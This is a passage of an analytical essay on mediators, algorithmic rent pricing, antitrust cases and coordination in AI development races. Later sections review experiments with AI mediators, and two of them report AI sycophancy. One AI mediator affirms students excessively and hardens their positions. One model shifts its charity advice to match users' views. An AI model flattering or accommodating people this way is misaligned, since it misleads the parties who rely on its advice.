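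Property managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommendations, a higher rate than for any device in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment. As in the experiment, some choices would have matched the recommendations anyway. Convenience and pressure may also have raised the rate. The government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that RealPage made recommendations easy to accept and time-consuming to decline, pushed clients to accept them automatically, and used pricing advisers to keep property managers following them.

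At least some landlords understood what they were joining. The Justice Department quoted one who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data and added, "That's classic price fixing."

### The effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, try to separate two functions of such software, helping each landlord respond to the market and recommending the rents that would maximise the landlords' combined profit. They collected rent and occupancy records from the 50 largest metropolitan areas for 2005 to 2019, and used surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted the software.

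During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged less than landlords of comparable buildings without it, and filled more apartments. In the recovery they charged more and filled fewer. The rent cuts in the slump are good evidence that these landlords were responding to the market, because landlords who were only colluding would have kept rents up.

However, in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software only improved forecasting, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopted it. Rising local costs could increase both rents and vacancies, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They used the results to test whether rents were more consistent with landlords each maximising their own profits or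 maximising their joint profits.

Before RealPage bought LRO in 2017, a model in which landlords maximized joint profit fit the data better than one in which each maximized its own profit, both among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users. The test found no significant coordination between the two groups. Since both groups faced the same local market, this is what one would expect if the shared software was responsible for the coordination within each group. The results for the merged company were inconclusive, possibly because RealPage continued to run the two systems separately.

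Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments they count as using the software, this comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. The estimate depends on their model of demand, and they never saw the algorithm. In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that fixed capacity can explain why the figure is so small. When nearly every building is full, renters who leave over a high rent have few other places to go, so each landlord can charge a high rent without coordinating.

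It is also puzzling that landlords would obey a recommended rent that maximises joint profit, since any one of them could usually earn more by undercutting it. In a single round, the recommendation would therefore fail the obedience constraint. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), uses this fact to test whether rents reflect shared information or collusion. It applies Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends correlated equilibrium to players who are also unsure about factors such as costs and demand. This equilibrium concept covers every outcome that some arrangement of information could produce in a single round. Rents inside that range might reflect only better information. Rents above it would require landlords to expect punishment for undercutting, as the petrol chains in Perth could.

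### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV.

The settlement allows RealPage to keep recommending rents, but with narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate them. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from active leases. It may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own conditions for automatic acceptance. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

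Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements in those suits. The defendants deny the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). Nine states are still suing, and a court refused to dismiss their case around the start of October 2026, according to *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026).

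US law treats a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects. But the Tennessee court chose to judge RealPage under the "rule of reason", which requires courts to examine whether a practice harms competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court did so because landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly, did not fully hand over their pricing to the algorithm, and faced no enforcement. Much of this would be true of any correlation device, so the features that make a device only advisory also make it harder to prosecute.

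### Coordination without a recommender

Rivals may coordinate without a common adviser if their own algorithms make the same mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell identical goods and decide whether to offer each customer a discount. Each firm's algorithm predicts whether the customer would pay full price, and algorithms trained on similar data or built from the same underlying model tend to make the same errors.

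Suppose a sale earns a firm 2 at full price and 1 at the discounted price. Three-quarters of customers would pay full price, and the rest will buy only at a discount. When the two firms quote different prices to a customer willing to pay either, the customer chooses the higher price one time in five. Each algorithm is correct for 80% of customers, and both firms charge the prices their algorithms suggest.

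| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers willing to pay the full price who are offered a discount by at least one firm | 36% | 20% |
| Customers needing a discount who are offered none | 4% | 20% |
| Each firm's average profit per customer | 0.759 | 0.775 |

Following the algorithm is an equilibrium in both columns, so neither firm has to promise anything. Customers are worse off when the errors are identical. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that consumer welfare falls as the errors become more correlated, as long as both firms follow their algorithms.

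The firms do not always gain. Let *θ* be the share of customers who would pay the full price and *R* the ratio of full-price profit to discounted profit. The firms prefer more correlation if customers who see two prices take the dearer one less often than

(*Rθ* − 1) / (2*θ*(*R* − 1)).

In the example, this threshold is one third. When customers shop around, a firm that charges the full price risks losing the sale to a rival's discount, and correlated errors reduce that risk.

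Firms may even give up accuracy to get correlation. In the example, both would earn slightly more from a shared algorithm that was correct for 77% of customers than from separate ones that were correct for 80%. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat choosing a less accurate but more correlated model as evidence of collusion, since that choice makes little sense for a firm acting alone.

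Drivers, builders and renters paid more because sellers in these markets coordinated, and the obedience constraints don't include their losses. A device that maximises the players' total payoff will therefore harm everyone else whenever doing so raises that total. A slower AI race might protect outsiders from a disaster, but a channel that lets developers coordinate on speed could also help them coordinate on prices, which is one reason antitrust law is relevant to a joint slowdown.

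### Courts and borders

Governments in a dispute sometimes follow a ruling that no one will enforce. In 1993 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast used Schelling's idea of a focal point to explain how the European Community built its internal market. Its members all stood to gain from freer trade, but each preferred a different way of organising it. In 1979 the European Court of Justice had ruled that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The ruling pointed to a general principle that goods lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others.

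Garrett and Weingast argued that the court made this principle stand out from the alternatives and helped governments agree on what counted as cheating. However, the example also involved enforcement, because national courts applied European law.

In 2004, the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams extended the argument to the International Court of Justice, which has no police or army. They argued that many disputes resemble the game of Chicken. When the court rules for one side, both expect that side to stand firm, so the other does best by giving way. A ruling can also supply information, such as what an old treaty means.

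In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, although Nigerian troops were stationed there. Nigeria at first rejected the judgment but agreed in 2006 to withdraw, and it completed the handover in 2008. The UN Secretary-General helped broker the agreement and several Western governments witnessed it, so the judgment was not solely responsible for the withdrawal. The losing side is less likely to comply with a ruling when it does not fear a clash. The United States, for example, rejected the court's 1986 judgment that it had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

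Court cases are a biased sample, because governments that agree to go to court may already be prepared to lose. In 2011 Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel reduced this problem by studying territorial disputes since 1945, including those that never reached a court. They assessed the legal strength of each side's claim and found that peaceful settlement was more likely when the law was clear and favoured one side. If both sides had a respectable case, there was no obvious legal outcome for them to settle on.

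Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. A government that defies clear law may damage its reputation with other states. Leaders may also find it easier to give up land if they can blame a legal principle at home. In 2006, Huth and Todd Allee found that leaders who expected strong domestic opposition to concessions were more likely to seek a legal ruling. Legal title also often follows long possession, so the side with the better claim may simply be the one that already holds the land.

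If reputation or domestic politics explains the law's effect, the law works by changing governments' payoffs, whereas a focal point changes only what they expect of each other. An adviser with no standing could not change payoffs as a court does, but it might still change expectations, as the mechanical spinner did in McAdams and Nadler's experiment.

Outsiders can pay for these settlements too. Most of the people living in Bakassi considered themselves Nigerian, and thousands left after the handover.

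## Mediators that collect reports, choose what to reveal, or act for the players

A recommender that only sends advice cannot get anyone to pace in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mediators sometimes can if they have more powers, such as asking the players what they know, deciding what each of them learns, promising them money or making their choices for them.

### Collecting reports

Suppose each company has an independent one in four chance of being close to a breakthrough, and privately knows whether it is. If neither is close, racing is ordinary commercial competition, and a company gets 9 by racing and 7 by pacing, whatever its rival does. If at least one is close, racing is dangerous and both companies face the usual stag hunt. Each gets 7 if both pace and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets −5.

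Advice alone doesn't change what either company does here. A distant company thinks its rival is probably distant too. Racing raises its payoff by 2 if the rival is distant and lowers it by at most 2 if the rival is close, so it races whatever anyone recommends. A close company therefore expects its rival to race with a probability of at least three in four, so it races too.

Suppose a mediator privately asks each company whether it is close. It recommends pacing to both if either says yes, and racing to both otherwise. If both companies answer honestly and follow the recommendation, a close company gets 7 instead of 0, and a distant one averages 8.5 instead of 6.75.

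This scheme is a communication equilibrium: no player can gain by lying to the mediator or disobeying it. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the concept in 1986. Forges and Ray explain that a designer need only consider schemes in which everybody obeys, as with correlated equilibrium, and also reports honestly.

In symbols, let *tᵢ* be player *i*'s type, meaning what it privately knows, and let *π*(*t₋ᵢ*) be the probability of the others' types. Let *p*(*a* | *t*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *a* after hearing the reports *t*. Then for every player *i*, every true type *tᵢ*, every possible report *rᵢ* and every plan *d* for responding to recommendations,

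Σ *π*(*t₋ᵢ*) *p*(*a* | *tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*) *uᵢ*(*a*, *t*) ≥ Σ *π*(*t₋ᵢ*) *p*(*a* | *rᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*) *uᵢ*(*d*(*aᵢ*), *a₋ᵢ*, *t*),

where both sums run over the others' types and all the recommendations. If the report is honest, this is an obedience constraint. If the report is false, it is a truth-telling constraint, which must hold even for a player who lies and then disobeys. In the example, the constraints are:

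- Obeying "pace": 7 ≥ 5, since the danger is real and the rival is pacing.
- Obeying "race": 9 ≥ 7, since neither company is close.
- Honesty when close: 7 ≥ ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 7 = 1.75, since a distant rival would race if it heard no alarm.
- Honesty when distant: ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 7 = 8.5 ≥ ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 5 = 8, since the best use of a false alarm is to race after raising it.

The last constraint is the easiest to break. The model so far assumes that a distant company gains nothing by slowing its rival. Suppose instead that when neither company is close, each gets an extra *g* if the other paces. A false alarm then yields 8 + ¾*g*, so distant companies report honestly only if *g* is at most 2/3.

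The mediator helps keep the companies honest by not revealing their reports. If the companies announced their reports to each other and paced whenever either claimed to be close, a company would gain from a false alarm for any *g* above zero. It would hear whether its rival was close, then race if the rival was distant and pace if the rival was close, for an average of 8.5 + ¾*g*. When the reports go to a mediator, the same company hears only "pace" and cannot tell whether its rival is close. One remedy in open talks would be for both companies to race some of the time when both claim to be close. With *g* at one half, that would have to happen about 21% of the time.

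### Why a peace mediator keeps secrets

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find the same advantage in a model of war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose each is equally likely to be strong or weak, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and a strong state fighting a weak one can expect 80% of what remains. A strong state then expects 0.64 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. The average is 0.52, so it would rather fight an unknown opponent than accept half the prize.

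The mediator asks each state privately how strong it is, then either proposes a split or walks away, which leads to war. Either state can reject a proposal and fight. For these numbers, the model gives the following results for the best mediation and the best honest open talks.

| | Confidential mediation | Open talks |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak states | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.64 to 0.36 (69%) or equal split (31%) | 0.64 to 0.36 |
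| Two strong states | Equal split (43%) or war (57%) | Equal split (18%) or war (82%) |
| Overall chance of war | 14.3% | 20.6% |

Weak states are tempted to claim to be strong. The threat of war if both states claim strength deters this bluff, but it also leads some states that really are strong to fight. In open talks, a strong state that learns its opponent is weak will never accept less than 0.64. This makes bluffing more profitable, so the talks have to collapse more often to deter it.

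The mediator can sometimes offer a strong state only half because that state does not know how strong its opponent is. When the state receives this offer, there is a 42% chance that its opponent is weak. Given those odds, fighting would yield 0.5 on average, so the state has no reason to refuse. Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement.

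Mediation may be no better than open talks unless the mediator can commit to walking away when it has said it will, even if a deal between two strong states is available. Hörner and colleagues also assume that the mediator is unbiased and that the states' secrets concern their strength. They note that other researchers found no advantage in private meetings when the secrets concerned each side's own costs of war.

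### Choosing what to reveal

A mediator may also have information that the players lack. In information design, it commits beforehand to a rule for what it will tell them. Suppose the next generation of AI is dangerous with probability one third, and an evaluator will learn whether it is. The companies are in the stag hunt if it is dangerous and in the prisoner's dilemma if it is safe. The two games differ only in the payoff from racing alone, which is 5 in the stag hunt and 9 in the prisoner's dilemma.

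With no information, racing alone yields 7 2/3 on average and mutual pacing yields 7, so the companies race. If the evaluator always reveals the truth, they can pace in the third of cases where the technology is dangerous. The evaluator could instead promise to issue a warning whenever the technology is dangerous and, at random, in half of the safe cases. After a warning, the chance of danger is one half, and racing alone yields 7 on average, no more than mutual pacing. The companies can therefore pace in two-thirds of cases. They benefit because each gets 7 twice as often as when the evaluator always reveals the truth.

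The companies know the rule, so they need not believe anything false, but they must trust the evaluator to follow it. An evaluator that always issued a warning to encourage restraint would have no influence, because its warnings would contain no information. Even with the right rule, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in any stag hunt.

### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that a mediator can make a race more dangerous by telling rivals how advanced the others are. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures enmity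 between the teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins more than reduced safety does.

Their model gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
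| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When both capabilities are public, even a very capable team cuts corners if its rival is close behind, and close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams. The third row is an exception, because with low enmity and little variation in skill, public information is safer than private information.

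*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A state whose performance is ahead by *x* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*mx*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 50.

Making states' capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow one cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, because states will take a lot of risk for even a tiny lead. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, and public information is safer than private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of *m*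 = 6. States that do not know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that do, but a mediator can hardly keep developers from knowing their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims, and the United States, believing itself behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed that the contest was close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The cases make the mechanisms plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model, and each has other explanations.

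Other researchers call for more openness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from their simulation games that mandatory transparency could be critical, even if only government officials saw the information. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests governments could make the race less intense by helping competing developers report incidents and share information.

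Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the information is used. In the Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. models, each side chooses its level of safety once, there is no agreement to monitor, and the sides disclose information about capability. The case for transparency is strongest when rivals have agreed to pace themselves and need to know about each other's conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, for example, pacing can collapse if new capabilities stay hidden for too long. A mediator could therefore try to confirm that each company is staying within an agreed limit without revealing how far ahead it is.

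Keeping the two apart is difficult. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that results from tests for dangerous capabilities often reflect a model's general ability. Competitors who see these results may therefore learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Leaked results could also point rivals towards research they had not thought promising, according to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a study of government AI safety institutes.

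Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is well advanced, and the rival may speed up. In Ding's worked example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. This falls to 8% if the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially.

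This is because reporting confidentially instead of publicly lowers a laboratory's payoff by only 0.25, while a rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3. If the rival accelerated after more than about 8% of public warnings (0.25/3), every advanced laboratory would choose the confidential channel. A public warning would then indicate that its sender was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the example, the confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, though Ding assumes that nothing leaks from it to the rival.

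### Acting for the players

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing even when nothing is hidden. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study a mediator that offers to choose for the players. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and it cannot control a player who declines.

Suppose the mediator paces for both companies if both delegate to it, and races for a company that delegates alone. Each company can now race, pace, or delegate. As before, A's payoff comes first.

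| | B paces | B races | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 7, 7 | −5, 9 | −5, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A delegates** | 9, −5 | 0, 0 | **7, 7** |

If B delegates, A gets 7 by delegating, 0 by racing and −5 by pacing, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. If B does not delegate, the mediator races for A, and A gets what it would have got by racing itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than racing, and it is better if there is any chance that B will delegate. This makes delegating attractive to a company that distrusts its rival.

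Mutual racing without the mediator remains an equilibrium, because a company that delegates alone still gets 0. But neither company would lose anything by delegating.

The scheme works because each company's pacing becomes conditional on the other's, which neither can arrange alone when both choose at once. The mediator must know who has delegated and control how fast they go. Delegation must also be irrevocable for the round. If A could take back control once the mediator had committed B to pacing, A would race and get 9, and B would foresee this. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study how a mediator's information affects its power in other games to produce outcomes that no group would want to leave.

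A mediator that punishes any holdout becomes risky with more players, because it may make the players who joined carry out the punishment, harming them too. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, simulated simple learning programs in randomly generated games. The punishing mediator did well with two players and two actions each, but it did progressively worse in larger games, and very few players delegated to it when they had many actions.

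Under a gentler proposed rule, each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for changes that leave no delegating player worse off than the submitted actions would. If both companies in the prisoner's dilemma submit "race" and allow changes, the mediator changes both actions to pacing. With two players, delegating to this mediator never makes a player worse off, but this isn't guaranteed for larger groups. In the simulations, this rule produced higher total payoffs than the punishing rule in most of the games.

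### Programs and payments

Players can cooperate conditionally without a mediator if each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. An equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) recalls Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 solution, a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both companies submit this program, both pace and get 7. If only one submits it, that company races and the other gets at most 0.

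Two programs meant to cooperate will race if one contains a stray comment or is written in a different programming language, because they are no longer exact copies. Oesterheld's alternative program paces with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but at every level there is some chance that the simulation simply paces, so the chain ends and both pace. If the probability of pacing outright is 5%, a program that always races gets 9 only 5% of the time, or 0.45 on average, compared with the 7 it would get by cooperating. Neither design requires the companies to trust a third party, but each company must let its rival read the program that will really make its decision.

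A mediator with money can change the players' payoffs and leave the choices to them. Madmon and Tennenholtz explain that a credible promise of payment can make players choose an existing equilibrium without the mediator paying anything. In the stag hunt, the mediator could promise 6 to any company that paces while its rival races. Pacing alone then yields 1 instead of −5, so pacing is better than racing whatever the rival does, and both companies pace without collecting the payment.

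The mediator must spend more in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual pacing is not an equilibrium there. To make pacing attractive, it must pay each company at least 2 whenever both pace, and also insure a company that paces alone. Alternatively, each company could leave a deposit of 6 that it forfeits if it races. Racing alone would then yield 3 instead of 9, and mutual racing −6 instead of 0, so both would pace and recover their deposits. But the mediator would have to collect the deposits before the companies choose and be able to see who raced.

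Rivals can also compensate each other without money. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The leader can stop sharing if the other country starts to race, so the pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### What each power requires of the parties

A mediator that only chooses what to reveal requires the least from the companies, at least when it has its own source of information. The companies give up nothing and need only believe that the mediator follows its announced rule. If the information has to come from the companies, they must also trust the mediator with their secrets. A mediator that collects reports always requires that trust, and the companies must also expect each other to report honestly, which is hard when a company could gain by reporting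 falsely.

Payments require fewer secrets but more evidence, because somebody has to establish who raced. A promise of compensation costs the companies nothing, but a deposit puts their own money at risk. A mediator that acts for the players requires the most from them, because each company must give up control of its development for as long as its rival relies on the arrangement. Submitting a readable program requires nearly as much, because a company must be unable to replace the program secretly for its submission to count as a commitment.

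When racing is the dominant choice, a mediator must be able to act for the companies, which is the most demanding of these powers. Collecting reports and choosing what to reveal help only if the companies would pace with enough information, or with slightly less than they have.

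## AI systems in the mediator's role

In the theory, a mediator already knows how much each player values each outcome, or can find out from a one-word report. Real developers would have to explain themselves at length, because whether a company can accept a slower pace may depend on its contracts, finances, safety research and guesses about rivals. Much of this information is confidential. A human envoy can take it into account, unlike a coin flip, but reads slowly and talks to one party at a time.

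An AI system might read every submission, search through more combinations of terms than an envoy could, and answer each party separately within minutes.

### "Deal" or "no deal"

One proposal, still an untested sketch, would give a language model the mediator's role. Several AI developers would agree on the instructions for a model that runs on hardware designed to stop even its owner from looking inside. Each developer would then send an encrypted statement of what it would really accept. For example, a developer might offer to stop training runs above a certain size if its competitors did the same and safety research was exempt. The model would look for a set of measures that every developer could accept. If it found one, it would report that a deal was possible and give the minimum terms. Otherwise it would report only that no deal was possible, and the system would delete the statements.

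Cryptographic methods can already calculate a result from several parties' secret inputs without revealing them. But the parties must specify the calculation beforehand, which is easy if they only want to know whether two numerical ranges overlap. A language model might also detect that two developers mean different things by "safety research" and suggest a definition that suits both.

The main attraction is that failed talks would do little harm to the participants. A company that admits it could accept a six-month pause normally weakens its position if the talks collapse. Under this scheme, its rivals would learn only that no set of terms suited everyone.

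Even with secrecy, the parties can still misstate their limits. Suppose A would accept a pause of up to six months, and B would accept any pause of at least four. If A hopes for a shorter pause and gives its limit as three months, the model returns "no deal", although both would have accepted five. A could also discover B's limit by submitting different limits until the answer changed. In Hörner and colleagues' model of war, the threat to walk away deters such tactics, but the proposal does not yet have a comparable rule. A verdict of "deal" also would not make anyone comply in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

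### Experiments on mediation between people

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. People who disagree about a political question each write their opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each person would endorse each draft. The participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups became less divided, and that the designers thought the system's main promise was saving time and working fairly at scale, not superhuman skill. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that such a system can combine thousands of opinions, but people still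 have to read the drafts and reply.

Endorsing a statement is much easier than obeying a recommendation. In Chicken, both companies would endorse a statement that both should pace, but each would have reason to race if it expected the other to pace. A recommender that maximised predicted endorsement would therefore choose advice that neither company would follow.

Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. However, the participants did not see anything an AI mediator had produced.

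Human mediators often interview each side privately before a joint session. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested whether a language model could do the same. They had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the AI system and 18 to professional mediators. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI system was better at inferring what the students wanted. Its typical error was 36% smaller than the human mediators'. Because each interview involves only one party, the system could also interview every side in separate conversations at the same time.

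But the AI mediator was too agreeable. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students who had talked to it rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while students who had talked to a person rated them as less important. A mediator that hardens each side's position in private makes agreement more difficult. In a second study, new instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 17%.

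Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied mediation in disputes that had already started. In their experiment, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with an AI-played buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

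The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also became less angry after the AI mediator intervened. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI mediator seemed to help them reach more valuable outcomes than the human mediators did, though the evidence is borderline. But 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can propose joint plans, but not that it makes people more likely to accept one.

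An adviser can also win people's trust without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them decide in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human ones. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £26 after talking to the AI system, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice. The model had no instructions to persuade anyone, and one with such instructions might have had more effect.

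The model's advice also depended on who it was talking to. When the researchers had it make the decision itself, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the users' views.

A recommender for rivals would have a serious fault if one of them could argue it into changing its advice. Suppose the draw in Chicken assigns A to race and B to pace. If B argues for racing and the model changes its recommendation, both companies are advised to race, and a collision follows. A designer could prevent this by fixing the recommendations before any conversation starts and letting the model explain but not change them.

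### Learning payoffs from disobedience

A recommender needs to know the companies' payoffs to calculate a good correlation device, but the companies may be unable or unwilling to state them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) shows how a recommender could infer the payoffs by repeatedly giving players advice and observing whether they follow it.

In Chicken, company A follows a recommendation to pace only if the probability that B is also pacing is no more than 3/5. The recommender is not given this threshold, but it can find it by varying the probability, which it controls by choosing and announcing the odds in the pack. It could first set the probability to 1/2. A complies, so the recommender tries 3/4. A races, so the threshold lies between the two, and the recommender tries 5/8. Seven such steps locate the threshold to within about 0.01.

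A threshold of 3/5 means that A's gain from racing against a pacing rival is two-thirds of its loss from racing against a racing one. The recommender needs only this ratio to write down A's obedience constraints. It cannot determine how large the stakes are, since doubling all of A's payoffs would not change A's choices.

With more than two actions, the method depends on the players being slightly irrational. Alanqary and colleagues assume that a player sometimes switches from the recommended action to any alternative that is at least as good, and more often when the alternative is much better. Over many rounds, the recommender therefore sees every such alternative. A perfectly rational player only ever reveals its favourite, so two different sets of payoffs can produce the same choices whatever the recommender advises. The number of rounds the recommender may need grows exponentially as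 the players approach perfect rationality.

These results exclude games with dominated actions, including the prisoner's dilemma. A company that always races when told to pace reveals that it prefers racing, but not whether pacing would reduce its payoff by 2 or 200. A mediator would need to know that number to pay the company to pace.

A recommender can also learn to give advice that players will follow without first working out all the payoffs. It guesses the payoffs, calculates a correlated equilibrium for that guess and draws its recommendations from it. Whenever a player disobeys, it discards the guesses that are inconsistent with what the player did. Alanqary and colleagues prove that the players' total incentive to disobey over all rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But this measure doesn't reflect how well the players do, so in the stag hunt, a recommender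 that always told both companies to race would get a perfect score.

Learning is also risky in a dangerous race. In the Chicken example, the recommender finds the threshold partly by giving advice that A rejects. When it sets the probability at 3/4 and A races, there is a one in four chance that B is racing too. The method also requires many rounds and players who judge each recommendation on its merits rather than disobeying to mislead the recommender.

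### Advice on which AI agent to send

Besides mediating a negotiation, AI can bargain for one side, as MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes. If each company sends an AI agent, the choice of agent is itself a game, and Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should intervene when the companies make that choice.

In one example, two firms choose language models to bargain over a contract. The second firm can also add a pricing tool, which strengthens its position. The first firm does best with a cheap model whatever the second does, and the second does best with a cheap model and the tool. Each receives a payoff of 3.90. If both used expensive models without the tool, they would receive 3.91 and 4.23. Advice cannot lead them to that outcome, because each would have to take a dominated action. A platform that banned the tool would raise their total payoff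 from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second firm's payoff would fall slightly, to 3.85.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also work through a case based on records of bargaining between 13 language models. Two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of the models to bargain for them, and the average results of each pairing serve as the payoffs. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the platform restricts Alice and Bob to Google's Gemini models, with one outdated version removed, their total payoff rises by about 11%. If the platform leaves the outdated version in, a second equilibrium appears that is worse than having no restriction.

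Another mediator recommends a pair of models and gives out vouchers if both Alice and Bob comply. This raises the total by nearly 30%, with vouchers amounting to about a tenth of the original total. The vouchers change the payoffs, so the gain doesn't measure what advice alone would achieve. The models' results are real, but Alice and Bob are hypothetical, so the case provides no evidence about whether people would comply.

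### When rivals consult the same model

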